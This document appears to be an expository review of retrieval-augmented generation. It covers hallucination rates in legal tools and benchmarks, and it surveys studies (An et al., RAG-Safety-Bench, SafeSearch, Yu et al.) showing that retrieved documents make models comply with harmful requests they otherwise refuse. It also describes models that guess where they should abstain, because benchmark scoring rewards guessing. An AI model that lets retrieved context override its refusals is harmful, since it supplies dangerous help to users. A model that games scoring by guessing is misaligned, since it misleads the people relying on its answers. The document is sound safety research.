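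The standard suits general facts better than an airline's rules. The experimenters could check each answer the model gave from its weights against a reference, but a deployed chatbot has no such reference. Under the standard, an answer also succeeds when the policy page lacks a rule and the model correctly supplies it from its weights. An airline that wants a page behind every statement would reasonably count that answer as a failure, because nobody reading the chat could distinguish it from an invented one. The airline needs to decide how to count such answers before it measures anything.

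Instructions may not be enough to control whether a model relies on retrieved documents or its own knowledge. In a pilot with 200 questions, Pandey told a 3B model to use the documents only if they helped and otherwise to rely on what it knew. Its accuracy was 12.5%, compared with 12.0% when he told it to answer from the documents and 19.5% with no documents. He offers several possible reasons, including that the added text draws the model's attention away from the question. He did not test this instruction on a large model.

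Documents can also conflict with one another or with other text in the input. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding a second description of some chess positions, with two pieces swapped. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%, even though the correct board was still in the input. In the simulated worlds, some notices contradicted what the model had observed, and even strong models partly followed them. But contradiction cannot fully explain the errors, because on one of the levels Claude Opus 4.6 gave false answers 42.0% of the time with an accurate notice and 28.4% with none.

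These conflicts were within the input, as when a current fare page is retrieved alongside an old blog post, so they do not measure how often a false document overrides a correct fact in a model's weights. Pandey's questions come closer, since the models lost many answers they had previously got right, but most of his oracle documents did not contradict those answers. The evidence here shows that added text can displace correct answers, but not how a current model responds to a direct contradiction.

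### The documents are insufficient and the model answers anyway

A document can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. Joren and colleagues call context sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

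The definition of sufficient context does not require knowing the correct answer in advance, so a system can apply it to live questions. Sufficient context can also be false. A sufficiency check would pass a superseded page offering bereavement fares "within 90 days of ticket issue" because the page answers the customer's question. The airline needs a separate check that its pages are current.

To apply the definition at scale, the team used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label each question and its documents. Its labels agreed with human ones on 93% of 115 difficult examples. It labelled the context insufficient for 55.4% of the questions in Musique, a test set whose questions require combining facts. Those documents came with the test set, which suggests that insufficient context is common even in carefully built collections.

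All three of the larger models abstained less once they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, although Gemini's initial 100% probably reflects its instructions as well as its knowledge. Abstentions should fall when retrieval supplies answers. But when the context was insufficient, the models still tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required several facts.

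Making a system abstain whenever context is insufficient would prevent many of these errors, but it would also discard correct answers. The strongest models Joren and colleagues tested were right on 35–62% of questions with insufficient context. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, sometimes the documents filled a gap in what they had learned, and sometimes they guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. A developer who measures only g, the wrong answers given without sufficient evidence, cannot tell how many useful answers such a rule would lose.

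Newer models still have difficulty recognising when the evidence does not settle a question. Liu and colleagues' test on Linux sessions included about 105 questions that the record did not contain enough information to answer. The models saw only what had appeared on the screen, not the full state of the computer, so the correct response was that they could not tell. GPT-5.5 got 23.1% of these questions wrong, Claude Opus 4.6 39.4% and Kimi K2.6 73.1%. GPT-5.5's error rate here was about 25 times its rate on questions about values visible in the record.

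The exact figure is uncertain by about eight points either way because there were so few questions. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and rated whether the record supported a clear answer, so some of the reference answers may also be wrong. GPT-5.5 was wrong on only 0.1% of comparable questions in the simulated worlds, where the input was tidier, so the weakness depends heavily on the setting. More reasoning did not reliably help. On the Linux questions, GPT-5.5 did best at its "high" reasoning level, with 15.7% wrong, but three other levels did worse than no reasoning.

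### Why models guess when they should abstain

Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to both the initial training and the way developers score models afterwards. They link the errors a model writes to the mistakes it would make if it had to classify statements as valid or false. For a model after its initial training, they prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, and the misclassification rate comes from a test with equal numbers of each. The term δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and the paper argues that it is small after initial training. An airline could have chosen almost any deadline for bereavement claims, so there are many plausible false statements for each valid one and no pattern to infer the rule from. A model that never saw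 the rule can do little better than chance at classifying such statements, so its misclassification rate is near 50% and the bound approaches 100%.

Retrieval can remove this difficulty by putting the rule in the input. When the search fails, the model must rely on its weights, and it can avoid an error only by abstaining or guessing correctly. Later training could teach it to abstain, but the usual scoring rewards guessing.

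This affects comparisons between models. In an example using the invented numbers from the start of the section, two models each receive 1,000 questions. For 900 of them the evidence is in the input, and each model gets 828 right and 72 wrong. On the other 100, the cautious model abstains, while the guessing model gets 40 right and 60 wrong. With one point per correct answer, the guessing model scores 868 and the cautious model 828, although the guessing model makes 132 errors and the cautious model only 72. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the cautious model scores 756 and the guessing model 736.

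A developer who picks the model with the higher benchmark score may therefore be picking the one that invents more policies. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a few specialised hallucination tests will change this while most prominent benchmarks reward guessing, so they propose changing how those benchmarks are scored.

The argument convincingly explains why models guess, but not why the models in Joren and colleagues' study guessed more once they had documents, since their training was the same in both conditions. The team suggests that any context may make a model more confident, even context that does not contain the answer. Scoring alone also does not explain why GPT-5.5 nearly always recognised unanswerable questions in a simulated world but missed almost a quarter of them in a Linux record. Even a model trained to abstain has to detect that the evidence is insufficient, which seems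 to be harder in a long and messy input.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a separate program decide when to abstain. Joren and colleagues used a simple statistical model to combine two signals into a score: the model's own estimate that its answer was correct, and a smaller model's judgement of whether the documents were sufficient. The system withheld any answer that scored below a threshold. In many of the tests, this raised the proportion of given answers that were correct by 2–10% compared with using the model's confidence alone. It made no difference for Gemma, the weakest of the models, on Musique, where most of its answers were wrong.

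The developer chooses the threshold, and a stricter one makes answers more accurate but leaves more questions unanswered. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on one set of questions, the method improved accuracy by more than 5% when the system answered about 70% of them. An airline that chose that setting would need staff to handle the other 30% or so.

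## How often systems with retrieval are wrong in practice

The experiments described so far mostly tested parts of a retrieval pipeline separately, for example by supplying the right document to see whether the model would use it. Users such as lawyers and airline customers see only the final answer. Tests of complete systems have found error rates from about 5% to more than 50%, depending largely on which questions the testers asked and what they counted as an error.

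### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

A New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, which gave lawyers an early reason to want a remedy. In 2023 and 2024, suppliers of legal research software offered retrieval as that remedy. Casetext claimed that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts". LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and bought Casetext, said that RAG cut hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) collected these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* and found that none of the suppliers had given clear evidence for them.

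The team, most of them at Stanford, assembled 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test to avoid suspicion that they had kept only the ones that made the tools fail. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70, such as those about overruled cases, depended on the place or date. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and, for comparison, GPT-4 without retrieval.

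A response counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support a key statement. It counted as incomplete if it gave no answer or gave a correct answer without sources. The team marked every response by hand. Another marker re-marked 48 responses without seeing the original verdicts and reached the same verdict on 85.4% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
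|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at about the same rate, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. It searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's lawyers, so it often had no material to answer from. Among complete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's contained a hallucination, compared with about 45% for each of the other two tools.

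All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 across the whole set. But when the two Thomson Reuters products gave a direct answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4, so much of their advantage came from answering fewer questions. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage because it was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which encourages guessing.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain a mistake. If errors occur evenly throughout the text, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its error rate from 21% to about 31%. By this rough estimate, length would explain less than half of the gap between the two tools.

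After the test, LexisNexis released a second version of its tool and described its promise as "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". An answer can still be wrong even when its links go to real cases. When someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case that a different judge had decided. Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and agreed only after the first results came out. Its executives disagreed about what counts as a hallucination. One seemed to mean only invented cases and laws, while another included any plausible response that was completely false.

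### What went wrong in the legal answers

Each tool lists the documents it retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare them with the answer and suggest one or more causes for each hallucination. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated responses and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI more, while Westlaw's tool more often retrieved useful documents but misinterpreted them.

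For example, a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, led Lexis+ AI to a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. Westlaw's tool found the right case on the online game Second Life but reported that the court had recognised players' intellectual property in what they created, when the passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

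Another common cause was a source that did not apply, for instance because it came from the wrong court or a later case had overruled it. This contributed to 23–38% of hallucinated responses, depending on the tool. Ask Practical Law AI stated that courts still apply the "undue burden" test to abortion laws, but the three articles it cited all discuss the end of that test. An airline has the same problem when its index still contains an old fare page, but a court ruling usually has no expiry date, and whether it still applies depends on later rulings.

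Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the text first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard may have made errors harder to find, because readers would see no citation for the statements most likely to be false.

A third of the responses from Westlaw's tool contained a hallucination, which contradicts the claim that retrieval had cut them "to nearly zero". The team did not test CoCounsel, so the results do not settle Casetext's claim. A law firm also can't use the results to predict how many of its own answers will be wrong, because the questions were deliberately difficult, and Magesh and colleagues state that their rates are not estimates for all legal queries. The tools' responses also changed during the study, so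 figures from spring 2024 may not hold for the current products.

### A harder test of newer models

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) took most of its legal questions from the Stanford set and used them to test newer, general-purpose models. The benchmark, published in February 2026, has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model wrote a follow-up question after each of the tested model's first two answers, so each conversation had three turns. Every question came with an instruction to cite sources in the text.

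To save money, the team used only 100 of the 250 opening questions in each subject other than programming and checked up to five claims per response, for at most 1,500 claims per model and subject. For each claim, a judge based on GPT-5-mini searched the web up to five times and read the full text of the most promising sources, including PDFs. It then checked whether the cited source existed as described and whether it supported the whole claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination.

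Programming answers rarely cite anything, so for these the judge assessed each response as a whole and failed it if it contained even one invented software package, function or setting.

The team tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning, each with and without web search. The models' hallucination rates are below.

| Subject | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search |
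|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average rate, almost entirely because of the research and medical questions. It also halved GPT-5.2's programming rate. But Opus 4.5's programming rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2's legal rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. Both increases are small enough to be chance, so they don't show that search did harm.

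On the legal questions, reasoning helped GPT-5.2 more than search did. Its error rate was 46.4% with neither and 33.5% with reasoning at the default level. Extra reasoning did not reduce errors steadily, as the rate was 28.8% at the lower level and 25.7% at the higher one. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every reasoning level. More reasoning also produced answers with more claims and references, and so more chances to be wrong.

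These legal rates aren't directly comparable with those of the 2024 legal tools, though they look no better. Magesh and colleagues counted responses that contained an error, while Fan and colleagues counted individual claims. If each claim had a one-in-three chance of failing, independently of the others, 87% of five-claim responses would contain at least one failure. The newer test was also stricter, since a claim failed if its source supported only part of it or if the citation gave the wrong year. The results therefore can't show whether a specialised legal tool is more reliable than a general model with web search.

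In every subject except programming, hallucinations became more common as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their earlier mistakes, because each answer depends on the whole conversation so far. Between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers to research questions reappeared later, but the share was below 10% in five of the seven models checked, so repeated references may not fully explain the increase. Follow-up questions may also have asked for more specific details. In programming, the rate fell, probably because requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function. An airline that tests its chatbot only with single questions could miss errors that appear in later replies.

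### Real sources that do not support the claim

A reference failure occurs when the cited source does not exist or the citation misidentifies it, such as when the airline's chatbot links to a page that isn't there. A content-grounding failure occurs when the source exists but does not support the claim. For example, the chatbot might tell a customer they have 90 days to apply for a refund and link to the real fare page, which contradicts that answer.

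Search reduced reference failures much more consistently than content-grounding failures. On research questions, Opus 4.5's reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. Fan and colleagues report that content-grounding failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

The reported content-grounding rates include claims with failed references, because the judge was told to mark a claim as unsupported whenever its reference failed. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate separates them from claims that had a working reference but unsupported content. The table shows the result per 100 claims on research questions.

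| Model | Source missing or misidentified | Real source, claim not supported | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |

With search, GPT-5.2 cited far fewer sources that the judge couldn't match. It attached just as many unsupported claims to real sources as it did without search, but because it cited more real sources, the unsupported share of claims with a real source fell from about 66% to 49%. For Opus 4.5, that share fell from about 74% to 24%.

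This may be partly because the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model that sees only a paper's title and a short extract can cite the paper correctly and still get its findings wrong. Fan and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited encyclopedias much more often, while GPT more often cited research papers. Opus 4.5's lower rate may therefore come partly from choosing sources it could read, rather than from reading them more carefully. The team did not rerun the test with a tool for opening PDFs, which would have helped separate these explanations.

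If that explanation is right, a model given the full text of an airline's policies should have fewer content-grounding failures than a model searching the web for papers. But Westlaw's tool had its own legal database and still reported the opposite of what some courts had decided, so full access to the sources is not enough to prevent such errors.

### What a 30% hallucination rate means

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* overstates the results when it reports that even the best model gives "incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases". The judge checked whether the cited source supported a claim, so a true claim with the wrong source fails. The share of false statements could therefore be well below 30%. Nobody can calculate it from the published rates, because the judge did not record whether each unsupported claim was true.

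The same problem affects the results without search. The model had to cite sources from memory, so a correct medical fact with a misremembered guideline title counted as a hallucination. The fall from 60.0% to 30.2% is good evidence that search helps a model give references that readers can check, but it probably exaggerates how much search reduced false statements.

The team also made the questions unusually hard, because a benchmark that every model passes cannot distinguish between models. Half of the research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations, chosen because models would have seen little about them in training. An airline's rules are also obscure, but customers mostly ask about a few dozen of them, and the airline can check that its search finds each one.

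The judge is another source of uncertainty. Two postgraduate students checked just over 120 claims from ten responses, all on research questions. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of reference decisions and 87.9% of content decisions, while the students agreed with each other on 92.5% of content decisions. If every disagreement went in the same direction, Opus 4.5's content-grounding rate of 29.5% with search could be anywhere from about 17% to 42%. Such errors are far too small to explain its fall from 83.9%, but GPT-5.2's fall of 22 points is less certain. The check didn't cover legal, medical or programming answers, so the judge's accuracy there is unknown.

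Both models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. More capable models generally did better in this test. For example, average rates without search fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2, both without reasoning. Rates for the newer models could be lower, but how much lower is unknown until someone tests them.

### Why short factual questions give much lower error rates

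Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says language models no longer hallucinate, according to The Decoder. Some test results come close to supporting this claim. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly. About 3% of the test's reference answers may be wrong, which would leave little room for a higher score. On LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics, models in the GPT-5 family hallucinated only about 1% of the time, even without web access.

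GPT-5 with reasoning but without search had an average rate of 64.8% in Fan and colleagues' benchmark. This result is compatible with those on SimpleQA because the tests require different kinds of answers. A SimpleQA question has one short, undisputed answer, so a search needs to find only one page that contains it. The harder benchmark requires a long explanation with a source for each claim, and then answers to follow-up questions about the details.

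An airline chatbot receives both kinds of question. "Can I apply for the bereavement fare after I travel?" has a short answer on a single policy page, so a system with good search should do well on it. A question about a ticket that combines two airlines, asked after several messages about lost luggage, is more like the harder test. The airline could measure error rates for the two kinds separately, since an average of 10% might combine 5% on the simple questions with 40% on the difficult ones.

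A separate experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests another way that a test can underestimate how often a system is wrong. They asked models 350 short questions, some about invented things, such as a mountain, and others about obscure but real papers and artworks. The models were more likely to guess, rather than abstain, when the subject was real. The team thinks this is because an obscure subject leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to prompt an answer but not to get it right. The test question about a discount for travelling beekeepers may therefore make a chatbot look more cautious than it is. The developer should also ask about real rules that few customers know, with the relevant page removed from the index.

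### What public leaderboards measure

Public rankings of hallucination rates also measure different tasks. The company Vectara has ranked models since 2023 by how faithfully they keep to documents supplied to them. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that the company later built a new automatic judge, guided by examples labelled by people, because existing hallucination detectors had limitations. The newer leaderboard covers summaries, answers to questions and text written from data. Models are given the documents, so the leaderboard does not measure whether a system would have found them.

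A Google model ranks first on Google's own benchmark of factual accuracy. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* recommends scepticism because companies have tuned models to do well on particular tests before. Google reduced this risk by keeping some questions private and accepting models from other developers. Hacks/Hackers also points out that newsroom work involves messier material and tighter deadlines than a benchmark. A company could use such rankings to shortlist models, but they don't show how often a model will be wrong with the company's own documents.

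### The work of checking citations

A program that tests whether links open would miss most of the hallucinations that remain after search. On research questions, reference failures made up about a quarter of Opus 4.5's remaining hallucinations and an eighth of GPT-5.2's. These failures included citations of real papers with the wrong author or year, as well as dead links.

Finding the others means reading the source. The two postgraduate students spent around ten hours checking ten responses, partly because they had to understand the papers before judging the claims. Magesh and colleagues point out that a lawyer who checks every statement and citation in a legal answer also loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save, but skipping the checks may breach the professional duty to supervise the work.

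An automatic judge is much cheaper. Fan and colleagues paid about $0.11 for the web searches for ten responses, in addition to the cost of running the judge model. But the judge disagreed with the students on about one content decision in eight. An airline could use such a judge to choose which replies its staff should read first, provided they also read a random sample of the replies the judge accepted. A lawyer about to file a brief still has to look up each case it cites.

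## How retrieved documents affect refusal of harmful requests

Retrieval can change whether a model refuses a harmful request, as well as whether its claims are true. Suppose someone asks the airline's chatbot how to get a prohibited item through airport security. The model refuses when it receives no documents, but it may comply when retrieval adds the airline's page on prohibited items and an instruction to answer from that page.

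Developers had reason to expect harmless answers from a model that sticks to a collection containing nothing harmful. Safety researchers studying retrieval therefore concentrated on attackers who plant harmful documents in a collection. An and colleagues tested the more ordinary case, in which nobody has tampered with the documents.

### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

Eleven models each received 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs ranked highest by BM25, a word-matching search method. The questions covered 16 categories, including malware, political campaigning and unlicensed legal advice. Another model, Llama Guard 2, marked each response as safe or unsafe.

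Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently when given documents. The table gives the share of unsafe responses for seven of the eleven. A document set counts as unsafe if at least one of its five paragraphs contains a harmful answer to the question. The last column is the average of the two before it, weighted by how often each kind of set occurred.

| Model | No documents | Safe document set | Unsafe document set | All document sets |
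|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses in seven of the 16 categories without documents and in all 16 with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe responses roughly tripled, but the absolute increase was small. Zephyr, a version of Mistral without the safety training, was already so unsafe that documents made no difference.

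Gemma-7B's low rate of unsafe answers is misleading. When the models were given 445 harmless questions with paragraphs that contained the answers, Gemma-7B answered only 42.5% correctly and declined to answer 22.2%, while every other model declined less than 5%. It often responded that the documents held no relevant information, so it probably declined some harmful questions for that reason and not because they were harmful.

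### Most unsafe answers came from safe documents

Wikipedia contains some information that could help someone do harm, mostly about malware in this experiment. But only 5.3% of the document sets were unsafe. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate breaks down as follows:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

Safe document sets account for about 82% of the unsafe answers, or roughly 420 out of 510, because they were 18 times as common as unsafe sets, while an unsafe set made an unsafe answer only four times as likely. Removing every harmful paragraph would lower the rate of unsafe answers only from 9.2% to 7.9%, assuming the affected questions then had the same rate as the rest.

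Mislabelled documents are unlikely to explain this result. The team called a document unsafe only if two models agreed that it was, which reduces false alarms but lets more harmful documents pass as safe. If truly safe documents had no effect and unsafe sets led to an unsafe answer 31.5% of the time, about 28% of the sets would have to be unsafe to produce the overall rate of 9.2%. That is more than five times the share the team found.

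The size of the increase is less certain, because it depends on the judgments of Llama Guard 2, which agreed with another automatic judge on 85% of responses. Llama Guard 2 may also make more mistakes when the model has documents, since a summary of a dangerous subject is harder to classify than a one-line refusal. Some of the categories counted as harmful are also debatable, since a legal publisher, for example, would want its chatbot to answer legal questions.

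### Which explanations the team tested

An and colleagues found that the results depended on the model's own safety, the safety of the documents and the model's skill at using documents. The models that were safest without documents were mostly the safest with them, apart from Gemma-7B. A single document was enough to change a model's behaviour, and more documents generally made it worse.

Telling the models to use their own knowledge as well as the documents barely changed the results, perhaps because many models already used their own knowledge when told not to. Given random paragraphs with the harmless questions, Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% correctly, presumably from its weights. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% correctly, but its unsafe responses still rose sharply with retrieval. A model that keeps to its documents on harmless questions can therefore become less safe with retrieval.

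The team also read a sample of unsafe answers that followed safe documents. In some, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it drew on a document explaining why people deny climate change, and how to respond to them, to write a speech promoting denial. In others, the model added harmful information from its weights that it had not revealed when given no documents.

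The team suspects that relevant documents make a topic seem acceptable, and that the model then puts helpfulness ahead of safety. Safety training mostly uses requests without documents, so an instruction to summarise sources may fall outside what that training covers. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them. The instruction and the documents changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

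### Controlling what the documents contain

In a later benchmark, *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated some of these factors by choosing the documents themselves instead of using search. They asked 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents; with an oracle document, which contained at least part of the harmful answer; with documents on the same topic that did not contain the answer; and with random documents on harmless subjects such as birds. All the documents came from Wikipedia.

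The experiments covered five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A response counted as harmful if at least two of three automatic judges rated it unsafe.

All five models gave harmful responses most often with the oracle document. With on-topic documents, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 gave harmful responses about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi-4's rate was slightly higher than without documents but still very low. Only Qwen 2.5 gave clearly more harmful responses than it did without documents, though far fewer than with the oracle document. Overall, the models were safest with random documents.

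In one case, Qwen refused to answer a question about a chemical agent when given no documents. With on-topic documents, it first wrote that they did not contain the answer, then gave harmful information anyway, presumably from its weights. With random documents, it wrote only that the answer was missing. This resembles what An and colleagues saw in their sample, and suggests that the topic of the documents can affect whether a model gives harmful information, even when the documents don't supply it.

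Besides the judges' harmfulness ratings, Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured accuracy, meaning how often a response gave the specific information the harmful question asked for.

| Model | No documents | Oracle document | On-topic documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
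| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Harmfulness rates were lower than these accuracy rates. Sometimes the judges overlooked a harmful answer because it read like history. In other cases, the model gave the information with a note that it was for educational purposes only. A response can also be harmful without containing the expected answer. Qwen's accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, or about five questions, with on-topic documents, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the change in its behaviour.

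Skill at using documents did not explain which models were least safe. All five models correctly answered at least 82% of a set of harmless questions when given an oracle document. Phi-4 scored highest, at 91.9%, but when the oracle document contained the expected harmful answer, it gave that answer less often than any other model. Five models are too few to show that more capable models are generally safer.

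### Refusing and failing to find the answer

Random documents made the models look safe partly because the models abstained more often. Without documents, Phi-4 refused a question about causing fatal accidents and explained that the request was inappropriate. When given random documents, it replied that the documents were about gardening and did not mention the subject.

An airline's chatbot might turn down a harmful request because the request is harmful, or only because the airline's pages don't contain the answer. Both replies are harmless, but the second gives less reason to trust the chatbot, because it may comply once someone adds a page with the answer. Anyone testing the chatbot should therefore include some cases where a retrieved document contains the harmful answer.

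Indira Saravanan and Fraser concluded that long inputs alone don't make these models unsafe, because the results with random documents were safe. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the random documents may have been much shorter than the on-topic ones. In their published example, the random documents total about 8,300 characters and the on-topic ones about 33,900. A stricter test would use random and on-topic documents of the same total length.

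### Why the two studies differ

Both studies found that harmful documents sharply increase harmful answers, and that a safety test without documents does not predict how a model will behave with them. With harmless documents, An and colleagues found large increases in harmful answers in most models, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear increase only in Qwen.

Differences in the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used questions with specific answers in a Wikipedia article and left out requests to generate harmful content. An and colleagues included requests for texts such as a misleading speech or a guide, which a model can put together from several harmless paragraphs. A document helps much less with a specific technical question if it doesn't contain the answer.

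The studies also used different documents. An and colleagues used whatever paragraphs BM25 retrieved, while the later study used longer extracts from selected articles, with a check that the on-topic ones did not contain the answer. The earlier study's documents are therefore closer to what a deployed search would return, but the later study provides better evidence about causes.

No model appeared in both studies. In the first study, Llama-3-8B gave almost no unsafe responses without documents, so adding documents could hardly lower its rate. The five models in the second study are mostly newer, and their safety training may cover more situations.

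The judges are another possible cause. In the later study, Llama Guard called 14.1% of all responses unsafe, ShieldGemma 16.9% and WildGuard 19.6%. They disagreed more on some subjects, such as financial crime, where ShieldGemma flagged 0.8% of responses and WildGuard 23.0%. The pattern across the four conditions was broadly the same with each judge, so the choice of judge affects the rates more than the main finding. Testing An and colleagues' questions under the four conditions, with the same models and judges, would help to separate these explanations.

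### Models that run their own searches

A search agent is a model that decides when to search, writes its own queries and can search again after reading the results. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared such agents with plain models and with simple retrieval, which always searches for the user's exact words. The table shows the share of harmful responses to 313 harmful requests.

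| Model | No documents | Simple retrieval | Search agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

Simple retrieval was usually worse than a search agent, probably because an agent can refuse without searching. The 14B agent was no more harmful than the plain model. Three of the four models belong to the Qwen 2.5 family, whose 7B version was unusually sensitive to on-topic documents in the later benchmark. The averages may therefore overstate the problem for other models.

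Harmful responses were most common when the agent had written a harmful search query. This doesn't prove that the search caused the harm, because a model inclined to comply with a request may also be more likely to search for it. Zhan and colleagues tested the cause more directly by filtering queries and documents for a 7B agent they had fine-tuned for accurate answers. The fine-tuning had raised its rate of harmful responses to 36.3%. Blocking harmful queries lowered the rate to 31.1%, while removing unsafe documents lowered it only to 35.2%. The small effect of removing documents fits An and colleagues' finding that most unsafe answers follow the retrieval of safe documents.

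Training for accuracy and safety together worked much better. It lowered the 7B agent's harmful rate from 36.3% to 0.2%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions, and the 3B agent's from 63.5% to 15.0%. But the same judge supplied the training reward and scored the final test, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's standards. After this training, the 7B agent searched in response to only 4.9% of the harmful requests, down from 68.6%. It became safer largely by not searching, so it could behave differently in a system that always adds documents.

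Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested agents that could search Wikipedia or the open web. On one set of 200 harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% without search, 85% with Wikipedia and 85–89% with web search. The refusal rate of the smaller Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 96% to 68% with Wikipedia and to 55–82% with web search, depending on the software that ran the agent.

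The paper's abstract claims that agents with retrieval often behave less safely than "uncensored" models, which have had their refusal mechanism removed. This holds mainly for the bias tests. In the main comparison, every agent refused at least slightly more often than the uncensored version of the same model on both sets of harmful requests. But in a separate test, a Llama 3.2 3B agent with neural search refused less often than the uncensored Llama, at 68% against 78% on one set and 36% against 54% on the other. The bias tests also included questions such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. A factual answer to such a question, with statistics, can count as a failure to refuse, although many readers would find it acceptable.

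With Llama 3.2 3B, one retrieved document caused most of the drop in refusals, and adding more had little further effect. Better search results did not make the model less safe. Yu and colleagues conclude that the presence of documents matters more than their content. The four-condition benchmark contradicts a strong version of this claim, since random documents were the safest and oracle documents the most harmful. Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents and the quality of the search, so their results don't show what unrelated documents would do.

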